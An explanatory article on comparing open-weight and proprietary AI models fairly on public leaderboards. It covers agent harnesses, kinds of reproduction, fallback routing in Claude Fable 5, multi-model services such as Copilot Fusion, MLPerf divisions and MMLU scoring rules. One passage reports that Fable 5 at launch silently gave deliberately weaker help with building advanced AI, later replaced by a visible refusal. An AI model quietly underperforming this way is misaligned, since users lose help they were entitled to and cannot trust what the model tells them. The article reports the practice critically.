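# Comparing Open and Proprietary AI Models Fairly on Public Leaderboards

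## What a leaderboard score depends on and what it means to reproduce one

A benchmark for AI models is a set of questions or tasks together with a method for scoring the answers. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by their benchmark scores. Each row, or entry, gives a system's name, its score, and whatever the people behind it disclose about how they got that score. Terminal-Bench, for example, is a benchmark of jobs that an AI system does by typing commands into a computer. In mid-2026, the top entry on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard was GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, at 83.4%, give or take 2.2 points. GPT-5.5 is an OpenAI model, and Codex CLI is a separate OpenAI program that lets the model read files and run commands. The 83.4% is the score for the two used together.

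Leaderboards like this one list open and proprietary models together. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with enough hardware can run it. For an open-source model, the Open Source Initiative's formal definition also requires the complete code for training and running the system, enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and terms that let everyone use, study, modify and share it. Outsiders can use a proprietary model only through its owner's product or programming interface (API).

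People often call open-weight models "open source". *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as models that are presented as open but come without their training data. Releasing only the weights falls far short of full openness on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, which runs from 0 to 100. A model with weights under the freest licence and nothing else disclosed would earn 6 of the 18 available points, or a score of 33. Olmo 3, whose developer shares all the training data, scores 89, and OpenAI's proprietary o3 scores 6.

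For a leaderboard, the difference matters mainly because of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Researchers can search an open-source model's training data for the benchmark, but an open-weight model whose developer keeps the data secret is no better than a proprietary one in this respect.

### From question to score

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from twelve public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's decision to stop reporting it to contamination and faulty tests. But its tasks are public and easy to follow. In one of them, django__django-11099, a user had noticed that the web framework Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checked usernames against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches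 just before a final line break. The human fix replaced the `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

The test begins with the evaluation software, which gives tasks to a model and scores the results. It restores Django's code to its state before the fix and supplies the text of the bug report. The agent harness then sends the model a prompt with the bug report and a list of tools. The harness is the software around the model that provides these tools, manages how much text the model has in view and controls when it stops. The model requests a file, the harness fetches it, the model requests a change, and the exchange continues until there is a patch.

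The grader then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, as *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes. One group contains tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and the other contains tests that passed before and should still pass. The model has no access to either group, and the task counts as solved only if every test passes. The score is the share of the 500 tasks solved.

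Every stage of this process affects the score, most obviously the choice of model version. The prompt also matters, although its effect can be small. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four evaluation programs that each word the same 198 science questions differently. When Epoch AI varied the wording and the randomness setting for one open-weight model, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce on so short a test. The harness matters far more. Epoch AI reports that changing it on SWE-bench Verified shifts GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.

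Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model may think before it answers, is harder to compare across entries. According to the method notes to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, a page of Terminal-Bench results, labels such as "high" and "max" are settings of each harness, not of the benchmark. The models in two entries marked "high" may therefore have done different amounts of thinking.

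The number of attempts has an exact treatment. A common measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Take a model that solves a task in two tries out of five. Its pass@1 is 0.4. Its pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. The probability that two tries both succeed, which matters more to someone who needs the system to work every time, comes out at 0.1. All three figures describe the same five tries. Attempts can also sit out of view inside the harness, since some harnesses, as Brand and Denain note, generate several solutions and submit the one that looks best.

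The grader can be wrong. In the task pylint-4551, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a patch that fixes the bug without defining a function by that name fails. The question set can also have faults. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points.

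The repairs hardly changed the order of the 19 agents, though (the rank correlation between old and new was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). A broken task tends to lower every agent's score, but a mismatch between one model and one stage of the test doesn't, so it distorts the ranking. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models through eight cybersecurity benchmarks, first with each benchmark's own procedure and then with a standardized one. Nine of the ten moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. They tested only cybersecurity, which they chose partly because such failures are easy to see there, so the rate may well be lower elsewhere.

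The components also interact. Buchanan and colleagues kept the OpenAI model fixed and found that switching from OpenAI's harness to Terminal-Bench's own, Terminus 2, lowered the score by up to 29.9 points. A larger time budget per task closed the gap, so the drop was mostly due to limited time rather than the harness itself.

How much of this can an outsider inspect?

| Component | Open-weight model | Proprietary model |
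|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact file, which a checksum identifies | A name and a date; the company can change what lies behind the name |
| Prompt | All of it, when the evaluator publishes it | The evaluator's part; a company product may add hidden instructions |
| Agent harness | Depends on the harness | Depends on the harness |
| Reasoning effort | The setting and the full reasoning text | The setting; some companies restrict access to the reasoning |
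| Number of attempts | Only from published logs | Only from published logs |
| Grader | Depends on the benchmark's operator | Depends on the benchmark's operator |
| Question set | Depends on the operator; contamination is checkable only if the training data is public | Depends on the operator; contamination is not directly checkable |

Much of the table does not depend on the model. Some harnesses, such as Cline and opencode, publish their full code, while Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Baltes and colleagues, exposes only parts. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 results include an entry that ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, in Claude Code, so people outside Anthropic can download the model but can't read all of the software that ran it.

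The left-hand column also assumes that evaluators run the model on hardware they control. Many pay a hosting company to run it instead. Epoch AI found that on one route to a hosted open-weight model, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so all three levels performed the same.

### Three kinds of reproduction

People who say they have reproduced a score may mean quite different things by it.

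The easiest kind of reproduction is rescoring, which means grading the saved outputs again. Nobody has to run the model, so it takes little work, and any change in the score comes from the grading. That change can be large. On one task, Berriche and colleagues found that the scoring program could read only two of the 1,000 answers from the open-weight Gemma-4. Both were correct, and because the benchmark left unreadable answers out of the count, the model scored 100%. Counting those answers as wrong gives 0.2%.

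Rescoring works as well for a proprietary model as for an open-weight one if someone kept the outputs. *Terminal-Bench* 3.0 saves each agent's finished work and grades it in a separate container, partly so that the work can be rescored later. When Terminal-Bench released version 4.0, it explained that a change in the first version number means users should rerun the benchmark, a change in the second means they should regrade saved work, and a change in the third means they can reuse old results. Version 4.1 then kept the same 66 tasks and changed only the graders. Rescoring across benchmarks is harder because evaluation programs store results in incompatible formats. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common format that can include the prompts and outputs behind each score. Rescoring cannot establish that the outputs came from the named model under the stated conditions.

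Reproducing a score requires a rerun, which means repeating the same test on the same system with nothing deliberately changed. With an open-weight model, an outsider can load the identical file years later and know that the model is the same. The outputs may still differ, because tiny rounding differences on graphics chips can change which word the model picks, even with the randomness setting at zero, and the text diverges from there. A proprietary model can be rerun only while the company still serves it, and the outsider has to trust the company that the model is the same. OpenAI supplies a "fingerprint" of its backend configuration, which helps outsiders detect a change but doesn't let them restore the earlier state.

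Published results have a poor record of being reproduced. Baltes and colleagues cite an examination of 85 software-engineering papers, 18 of which used OpenAI models and supplied their materials. Only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five results could be fully reproduced. Missing materials explain much of this, so the failures can't all be attributed to the models being proprietary.

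The most demanding kind of reproduction is to repeat the test with independently written software. If the score is about the same, it probably did not come from a quirk in the original program. Harbor's *SWE-bench Verified* lists several such comparisons, all with proprietary models. Harbor is a framework for running agent benchmarks, from the team behind Terminal-Bench. With the agent and model unchanged, the original software and the Terminal-Bench version both gave o4-mini 53.11% and Claude Opus 4 66.4%, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 66.8% and 67.0%. A later check on GPT-5 mini was less close, at 56.3% and 54.5%. On the science questions mentioned earlier, Epoch AI compared developers' own scores with its standardized runs of models from 2023 to 2025 and found that most agreed closely. So independent repetition can succeed with proprietary models, at least on well-specified tests, until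 the company withdraws the model and only rescoring is possible.

### Two meanings of fairness

A reproducible comparison can still be unfair, and people disagree about what counts as fair. Some hold that a fair test gives every system identical conditions, while others hold that it gives each system the conditions in which it performs best.

In an invented example, an open-weight model called Alder and a proprietary model called Birch both attempt 100 coding tasks. The shared harness lets a model change a file only by rewriting the entire file. Birch's developer trained it to make small edits with a special tool, and without that tool it damages long files.

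| Tasks solved out of 100 | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the shared harness | 60 | 55 |
| Each in its best harness | 62 | 70 |

Alder scores higher when both models run under identical conditions, and Birch scores higher when each runs with its best setup. Both results are valid, but the first row is the better guide to how the models perform with the same setup, and the second to what a user gets from each when it is well set up.

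On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, the order of some models changes with the harness. In Terminus 2, the harness that Terminal-Bench supplies, Claude 5 Fable scored 80.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.2%. In their makers' own harnesses, GPT-5.5 led by 83.4% to 83.1%. Both gaps are within the margins of error, so this reversal may be noise. The evidence from Google's models is stronger, although the margins overlap there too. Gemini 3 Pro beat the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro by 74.4% to 70.3% in Terminus 2, but lost to it by 66.3% to 70.7% in Google's Gemini CLI. Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher in Terminus 2 than in Gemini CLI, so a model does not necessarily do best in its maker's harness.

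Test conditions that are identical on paper can differ in practice. One of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited limits every answer to five tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The service through which they reached GPT-5.4 doesn't accept a limit below 16, so every request failed and the model scored 0.3%, from stray letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4%. Letting each system do its best, however, has no natural stopping point, and Epoch AI warns that tailoring the harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test. It recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products to find out what the frontier can do.

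Leaderboard operators fix some conditions and let entrants choose others. Terminal-Bench lets entrants use any harness but holds them to the same tasks and time limits. In September 2025 it removed an apparent new top entry, an agent called OB-1, because its developers had given every task 30 minutes when the limit for most was five. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) compares this to giving one student extra time in an exam. OB-1's developers resubmitted with the correct limits and still took first place.

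Which meaning a reader needs depends on what they use the ranking for. A company deciding whether to pay for a proprietary model or run an open-weight one wants scores for the set-up it would install, and a misleading row can cost it money or leave it with the weaker system. A researcher testing a new method needs everything else held constant, because otherwise the gain may have come from the harness. People who use leaderboards to judge how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones, including some in government, are the most likely to be misled, because they read small differences as progress. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, going from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 in the same harness added 9.2 points, while moving Gemini 3 Pro from one harness to another made a difference of 8.1 points.

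## Deciding whether to rank models, agents or commercial services

Before choosing prompts or graders, anyone who builds a ranking has to decide whether each row stands for a model, an agent or a commercial service, and readers need to know which. A model here means one version of a trained system by itself. An agent is a model working inside a harness, such as GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI. A service is whatever customers get when they pay for access, which may include safety filters, hidden instructions and other models that the company adds.

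Researchers who want to know which model is better, or how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones, need a ranking of models. An engineer with a backlog of bugs needs a ranking of agents, and probably doesn't care whether an agent's results come from the model or the harness. Someone choosing a subscription needs a ranking of services.

An open-weight model can appear in all three rankings, because a researcher can download it, a developer can put it in an agent harness, and a hosting company can sell access to it. Outsiders can use a proprietary model only as part of a service, so they have to work out how much of the service's score is due to the model.

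### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download, objected that evaluations favour proprietary services. The provider of such a service can route requests between models, fall back from one to another, or combine several without outsiders seeing it. An evaluator who downloads an open-weight model normally tests only that model.

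The entry at issue was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Anthropic built it on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, and added classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for possible misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (here, extracting Claude's abilities to train a competing model), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously, accepting that they would flag some harmless requests, and put the rate at under 5% of sessions.

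Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release, with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on. The entry scored 64.9, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5, on the company's Intelligence Index, which combined ten benchmarks. The fallback was used on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning and knowledge, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, a set of real-world work tasks.

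There are three replies to Delangue's objection: the ranking compares services, the entry was labelled, and the second model was weaker than the first.

There is good evidence that the fallback was labelled. Artificial Analysis named the fallback model in its launch announcement and reported how often it was used, and its *Comparison of Models* later listed the entry as "Claude Fable 5 (with fallback)". According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, its API also returned the name of the model that answered. The switch was harder to spot in Claude Code. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Code recorded it in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had responded.

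The same release contained a better example of what Delangue was worried about. The Batch's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) describes how Fable 5, at launch, also gave deliberately weaker help with building advanced AI. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card but didn't notify users when it happened. After an outcry, the company replaced the practice with a visible refusal or fallback. Although the hidden limit would have lowered scores rather than raised them, it shows that a company can change what a service does without any sign in the answers.

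The fallback to Opus 4.8 probably lowered the score compared with running Fable 5 unguarded, since Opus 4.8 was about 3.5 points behind on the index. But it raised the score compared with counting each refusal as a failure. If every task counted equally and Opus 4.8 earned its usual 61 or so on the redirected ones, its answers would add about 5 points (8% of 61), as much as the lead over GPT-5.5. The true figure could be well above or below this, because the ten benchmarks differ in size and in how often the fallback happened.

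Vals AI, another evaluation company, scored its tests both ways. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the choice barely changed Fable 5's overall Vals Index score, which was 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. But on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions that Epoch AI used in its comparison of prompts, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved the entry from second place to 94th. With the fallback, Opus 4.8 had supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers.

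Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 finished without the fallback. On those tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. With the redirected tasks included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. In this case the fallback did little to improve Fable 5's score. But leaving out the redirected tasks changes the test, so the comparison is fair only if every rival is scored on the same remaining tasks.

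The remaining reply, that the ranking compares services, correctly describes what Artificial Analysis measured, and a customer who switches the fallback on does get both models. But the launch announcement put Anthropic nearly 5 points ahead of "any other lab's best model", which is a claim about models. The measurement was sound and the label was honest, but the score can't support that claim without a further step, such as reporting the result both ways, as Vals AI did.

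### Recording which model answered

A leaderboard that ranks services needs to describe each one precisely, because two customers of the same company can get different things. Anthropic's own apps redirected flagged requests automatically, but its API refused them unless the customer had turned redirection on. An evaluator who tests through the API therefore chooses which service to rank by turning redirection on or leaving it off.

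The share of tasks with a fallback can also be a poor measure of how much work the second model did. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that once a conversation has fallen back, later requests in it can go straight to the second model for about an hour. One flagged message early in a long agent task may therefore send most of the work to the second model. When Artificial Analysis tested the successor, Claude Fable 5.1, in September 2026, it reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. The share of tokens is a better measure of how much work each model did, though this figure isn't comparable with the earlier 8% of tasks.

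Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) open evaluation software, records which model produced each answer and counts the fallbacks on each task. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a refusal is normally scored, typically as zero, which makes it look the same as a genuine failure. Evaluators can set Inspect to raise an error instead of scoring the refusal.

None of this helps if the company doesn't report the switch. Inspect gets the name of the model that answered from the company's interface, so its log would not show an unreported switch.

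### Copilot Fusion, a service made of several models

Asking how the main model would score alone makes sense for Fable 5, but not for Copilot Fusion, which GitHub (2026) released on 28 October as an option in Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub tells users who pick it that "you aren't selecting a specific model". They choose an effort level (Standard, High or Max), and the system decides which models to use for each prompt.

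Sometimes one model does the whole task. In what GitHub calls a cascade, a cheaper model writes a draft, and a stronger model takes over the task if the draft fails a quality check. In a critique, one model writes a draft, another reviews it and the first revises it. GitHub bills the customer for every model used.

Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Sol among the models Fusion can call. On Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, Fusion Max finished 2 points behind Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, at about half the cost per task. GitHub (2026) announced in November that Fusion Max had scored 71.2% on the public Terminal-Bench 4.1 leaderboard, 5.4 points ahead of Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

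So a system that uses Opus 5.5 and some cheaper models can beat Opus 5.5. Because a weaker model can still add to a combination, a fallback model can't be assumed harmless just because it is weaker. It is unclear how much of Fusion's lead came from combining models, because GitHub's harness also contributed to the score.

Even the label "agent" fits Copilot Fusion badly, because an agent entry normally lists a fixed model, harness and settings. Copilot Fusion's entry lists no models, and its line-up changes, whereas Devin Fusion's entry in the same test lists both of its models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The announcement of Copilot Fusion's 71.2% score also added Claude Sonnet 5.5 to Fusion Max, but didn't specify whether the score came before or after that change. Administrators can also block particular models, so a company that has blocked some of Fusion's models will be running a different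 system from the one tested.

The score is still useful to someone deciding whether to pay for Fusion, but it doesn't show the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. A developer could build a similar router from open-weight models, and that router would be the fair comparison for Fusion.

### Separate divisions in hardware testing

People who test computer hardware have a similar problem. MLPerf Inference, a benchmark suite from the engineering consortium MLCommons, measures how fast a system can run a trained model. A chip maker free to pick any model could get a fast result by choosing one that needs less computation, and nobody could tell how much of the speed came from the chip.

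MLCommons deals with this through two divisions, described in its *MLPerf Inference*. In the Closed division, everyone must use the same model as the reference implementation, the standard version of the test. Submitters may rewrite the software around it, so differences in speed reflect hardware and software. In the Open division, they may use a different model or retrain the existing one. Each benchmark has a fixed dataset and a quality target.

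Every Closed row gives the submitter, the software, the processors and a link to the code. Open rows can also show notes and the model the submitter used. A 2024 version of MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* requires anyone who compares results to identify any difference in division and state any way an Open result would not qualify as Closed.

A leaderboard of AI models would have to reverse this arrangement, because the model is now what is being tested. A closed division would fix the harness, prompt and compute budget and let only the model vary. An open division would accept any agent or service that follows the rules on tasks and time. Fable 5 would be an open entry if it used its fallback, but could be a closed entry if its refusals were left as refusals.

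The analogy is weakest for proprietary models. MLCommons can require a specific model because every submitter has a copy of it. A leaderboard operator can give every model the same harness, but can't inspect what happens behind a company's interface. The operator would therefore have to rely partly on the company's word that a proprietary entry in a closed division followed the division's rules.

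MLCommons also sorts results by availability. "Available" systems contain only parts that people can buy or rent, "Preview" systems must be ready by the next round, and a third category covers research and internal systems. AI leaderboards could use the same categories. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had the same underlying model, but most customers could use only Fable 5, and a reader choosing a service needs to know which one is available.

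### What the SWE-bench filters separate

The SWE-bench site already has something close to two divisions. According to the SWE-bench team, the full Verified leaderboard compares systems of any kind, from simple loops around one model to systems that make several attempts and review them. To compare models, the team also runs each one in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with only a command line. Readers can switch between the two views with an "Agent" menu. In November 2026, the site's front page described the mini-SWE-agent view, called "Bash Only", as the default for Verified.

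The front page also explains two marks that an entry can carry, one for open-weight models and one for runs that the SWE-bench team performed or checked. The legend has no mark for open agents, meaning agents whose code is public. A reader can get an open agent by choosing mini-SWE-agent, but the marks don't show which of the other agents are open.

A filter for open-weight models and a filter for open agents would select different entries. An open-weight model in a closed commercial harness would pass only the first, and a proprietary model in mini-SWE-agent would pass only the second. Someone who wants to run the whole system independently needs an entry that passes both. On the full leaderboard, the open-weight mark can't isolate the gap between open-weight and proprietary models, because the harnesses also differ. In the Bash Only view, the model is the main difference between entries.

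Even in that view, the harness version matters. The team says results from versions 1.x and 2.x of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because models issue commands differently in the newer version.

### Matching the ranking to its purpose

Artificial Analysis notes that the results in its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* apply to specific combinations of agent, model and settings, not to product names. The table applies the same caution to readers' four most common purposes. The last row is for people who assess a model's risks and need to know its abilities without its safeguards. Measuring those abilities usually requires the developer's cooperation.

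| Purpose | Unit to rank | Hold fixed | May vary | Claims the result cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the better model, or measure the gap between open-weight and proprietary models | One model version, with no fallback | Harness and its version, prompt, compute budget, tasks, grader, treatment of refusals | The model | That a product built on the winner is the best product; that each model performed at its best |
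| Choose an agent for a job | A named combination of model, harness and settings | Tasks, time limits, grader | Model, harness, prompts | That the model alone earned the lead; that it would do as well in another harness |
| Choose a service to buy | The product as customers receive it, with the date, plan and settings | Tasks, grader, the settings a customer would use | Anything behind the interface, including fallbacks and combinations of models | That any one model is the best; that open-weight models trail by the same margin; that the service will score the same next month |
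| Judge what a guarded model could do | The underlying model with its safeguards off | The same conditions as for comparing models | The model | That ordinary customers can get this performance |

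## Setting prompts and scoring rules for question-and-answer tests

Anyone ranking models has to give them all the same test, and multiple-choice exams are the easiest to hold constant. The best-known one, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has four-option questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics and law. Even with a multiple-choice exam, evaluators have to decide how to get an answer from each model.

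A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability, picking a token, and repeating. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, or let the model write an answer and extract its choice from the text.

### One question under five scoring rules

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an MMLU question about how glucose enters a muscle cell. The correct answer is option A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", while option C is "via hexokinase".

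Suppose the correct answer to a question is A and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The model gives "The" a 50% probability of coming next, the letter A 20%, B 15%, C 3% and D 2%. An evaluator who compares only the four letters marks the model right. If the model writes freely, it starts with its most probable token and produces "The correct answer is A". A scoring program that expects the letter to come first marks that response wrong.

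Evaluators can also score the text of each option instead of its letter, which *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls cloze scoring. The program appends each option to the question separately, so the model never sees the alternatives and their order can't matter. It then adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

log P(option) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n),

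where each probability takes the question and the earlier tokens as given. Every extra token lowers the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so some evaluators divide by n. Suppose option A has nine tokens and a total of −9, C has four tokens and a total of −6, and the other two options do worse on both measures.

| Scoring rule | What the program compares or reads | Choice | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
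| Probability of each letter | A 20%, B 15%, C 3%, D 2% | A | Right |
| Probability of each option's text, total | A −9, C −6 | C | Wrong |
| Probability of each option's text, average per token | A −1, C −1.5 | A | Right |
| Written answer, letter must come first | "The correct answer is A" | None | Wrong |
| Written answer, letter may come last | "The correct answer is A" | A | Right |

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which introduces a test of advanced mathematics, points out that probability scoring leaves no text to misread and that its scores don't depend on random sampling. But the method gives credit for answers that the model would not have written. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the right letter was the most probable of the four, yet the model would have written "Zygote". Hugging Face suspects that this helps weaker models too much. The method also reads the probabilities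 before the model reasons, so it is of little use for judging a model that thinks before it answers.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) extended cloze scoring in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* by turning questions and answers into plain statements and ranking these by probability. Across 95 models and ten datasets, the rankings differed systematically from the answers the same models gave when asked.

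### Why proprietary models often get a different test

Probability scoring needs access that many companies don't sell. The research lab EleutherAI maintains evaluation software called lm-evaluation-harness. EleutherAI's *API Model Backend* explains that the software can run probability-scored tasks such as MMLU only through a completion interface, which continues the text it receives, and not through a chat interface, which replies to messages. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* adds that the interface must also support "echo", which returns the probabilities of text that the evaluator supplied. Cloze scoring needs echo because the model would never have written most of the answer options itself.

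Anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware can get all of its token probabilities. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) reports that Anthropic's interface for Claude 3 did not provide them. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an OpenAI error message stating that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". However, *MORABLES* (2025) used the 20 most probable tokens that OpenAI returns for GPT-4o, which consistently included the answer letters, and a user in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* got probabilities from those models with reasoning switched off. These probabilities may be enough to compare answer letters, but not to score the full text of every option.

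A leaderboard that scores open-weight models by probability and proprietary ones by their written answers is comparing two different measurements, which can give very different results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports both for the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on the same 1,000 MMLU questions. Written answers scored 77.2% without worked examples and 75.2% with five. Letter probabilities scored 75.8% after a plain prompt but 21.1%, worse than guessing, after a chat template.

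A chat template is a set of markers in a model's input that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Verma's scoring program looked for the answer letter at the start of the model's reply, but with the template in place, the reply did not always start with the letter. This mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so adding a fixed number of points to every score would not correct for it.

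### The 2023 dispute over LLaMA-65B

In 2023 this kind of mismatch changed the order of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a major public ranking of open-weight models. Users noticed that LLaMA-65B, the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face investigated by running eight models through three programs: the MMLU team's original code, Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), and the version of lm-evaluation-harness behind the leaderboard.

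| MMLU score (%) | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The original code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM gave credit only if the model's most probable next token was the right letter. lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of the letter and the option's full text. The prompts also differed slightly, since lm-evaluation-harness left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices".

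Falcon-40B led only under lm-evaluation-harness. Under the other two programs, LLaMA-65B beat it by 6.6 and 7.8 points. The weakest models scored higher under lm-evaluation-harness than under the other two, while LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower. lm-evaluation-harness also had a separate problem with how it split text into tokens. In the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that a later version with a fix raised LLaMA models' scores by about 5 points on average.

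Contributors to lm-evaluation-harness then changed its MMLU test to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. The HELM leaderboard that Mai and Liang launched in 2024 had every model write the letter of its answer because some companies didn't provide probabilities. Multiple-choice questions have since become much less important for testing frontier models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1 of its index, none of them multiple-choice. This removes the problem with probabilities, but it makes the score depend more on the prompt and on the method for reading the answer.

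### How far the prompt and the grader move a score

By 2024 researchers had shown that changing the capital letters, spaces or separators in a prompt could shift a model's score, but they had mostly tested smaller open-weight models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 along with six open-weight models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing their meaning, and recorded the largest drop in score from each type of change.

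Typos and similar damage to words lowered the two proprietary models' scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points on average, and the open-weight models' scores by between 7.1 and 9.4. Stray quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt lowered the proprietary models' scores by less than 2 points, but lowered the open-weight models' scores by between 5.4 and 21.6. Two evaluators' templates are more likely to differ in punctuation and line breaks than in typos, so a careless formatting choice could make open-weight models look further behind than they are. These are worst cases, though, and a competent evaluator would avoid most of them.

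Romanou and colleagues also separated the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the questions. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question across prompts.

If a model gets one question right under all four of its prompts and another right under two of the four, the total variance in its scores is 0.1875. Of this, 0.0625 lies between the questions and 0.125 within them, so the prompt accounts for two-thirds of the variance. In the experiment, the prompt accounted for roughly half in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the proprietary ones. Some of that share is probably due to chance, because each model answered each version of a question only once.

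A single change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Even a swap between two neighbours counts, so the figure sounds worse than it is. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, tried three prompts on 15 models and found that some models moved up to seven places in the overall ranking, but the strongest and weakest groups stayed separate. The models in the middle had nearly equal scores, so a tiny change in score could move one of them several places.

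Worked examples placed before a question can affect a model's score more than the question's wording does. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its MMLU score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. This result covers only one model and five orders, so the usual effect may be far smaller. The prompting method also decided a prominent comparison between proprietary models. Mai and Liang recount that Google used an elaborate method, in which the model reasoned first, to get 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, and reported it next to a GPT-4 score that came from five plain examples. With five plain examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

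The rule for extracting the answer can be just as important. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems and scored it with three different rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave 90.4%, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

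For open-ended answers, many evaluators now use another AI model as the grader. Romanou and colleagues cite several studies of self-bias, an AI grader's tendency to prefer text that it generated itself. The possible damage is easy to calculate. If a model's true accuracy is a, and the grader rejects a share r of its right answers and accepts a share f of its wrong ones, the published score is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f.

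If a model is right 60% of the time, a grader that accepts an extra 5% of its wrong answers adds 2 points to its score. A grader distorts the gap between models in this way only if it accepts a higher share of one model's right answers or wrong answers than of another's. A grader from the same family as one of the models may well do this.

Artificial Analysis tries to limit this in AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, by dividing the grading among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each pass-or-fail check has one judge, which grades it for every model tested.

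### What evaluation software fixes and records

Evaluators have to make these choices, but they can disclose them. In lm-evaluation-harness, each task has a configuration file that sets the prompt, the worked examples and the rule for extracting answers. Users can share these files, according to a copy of the project's README on ecosyste.ms. Each task also has a version number, and the program can save the model's answer to every question.

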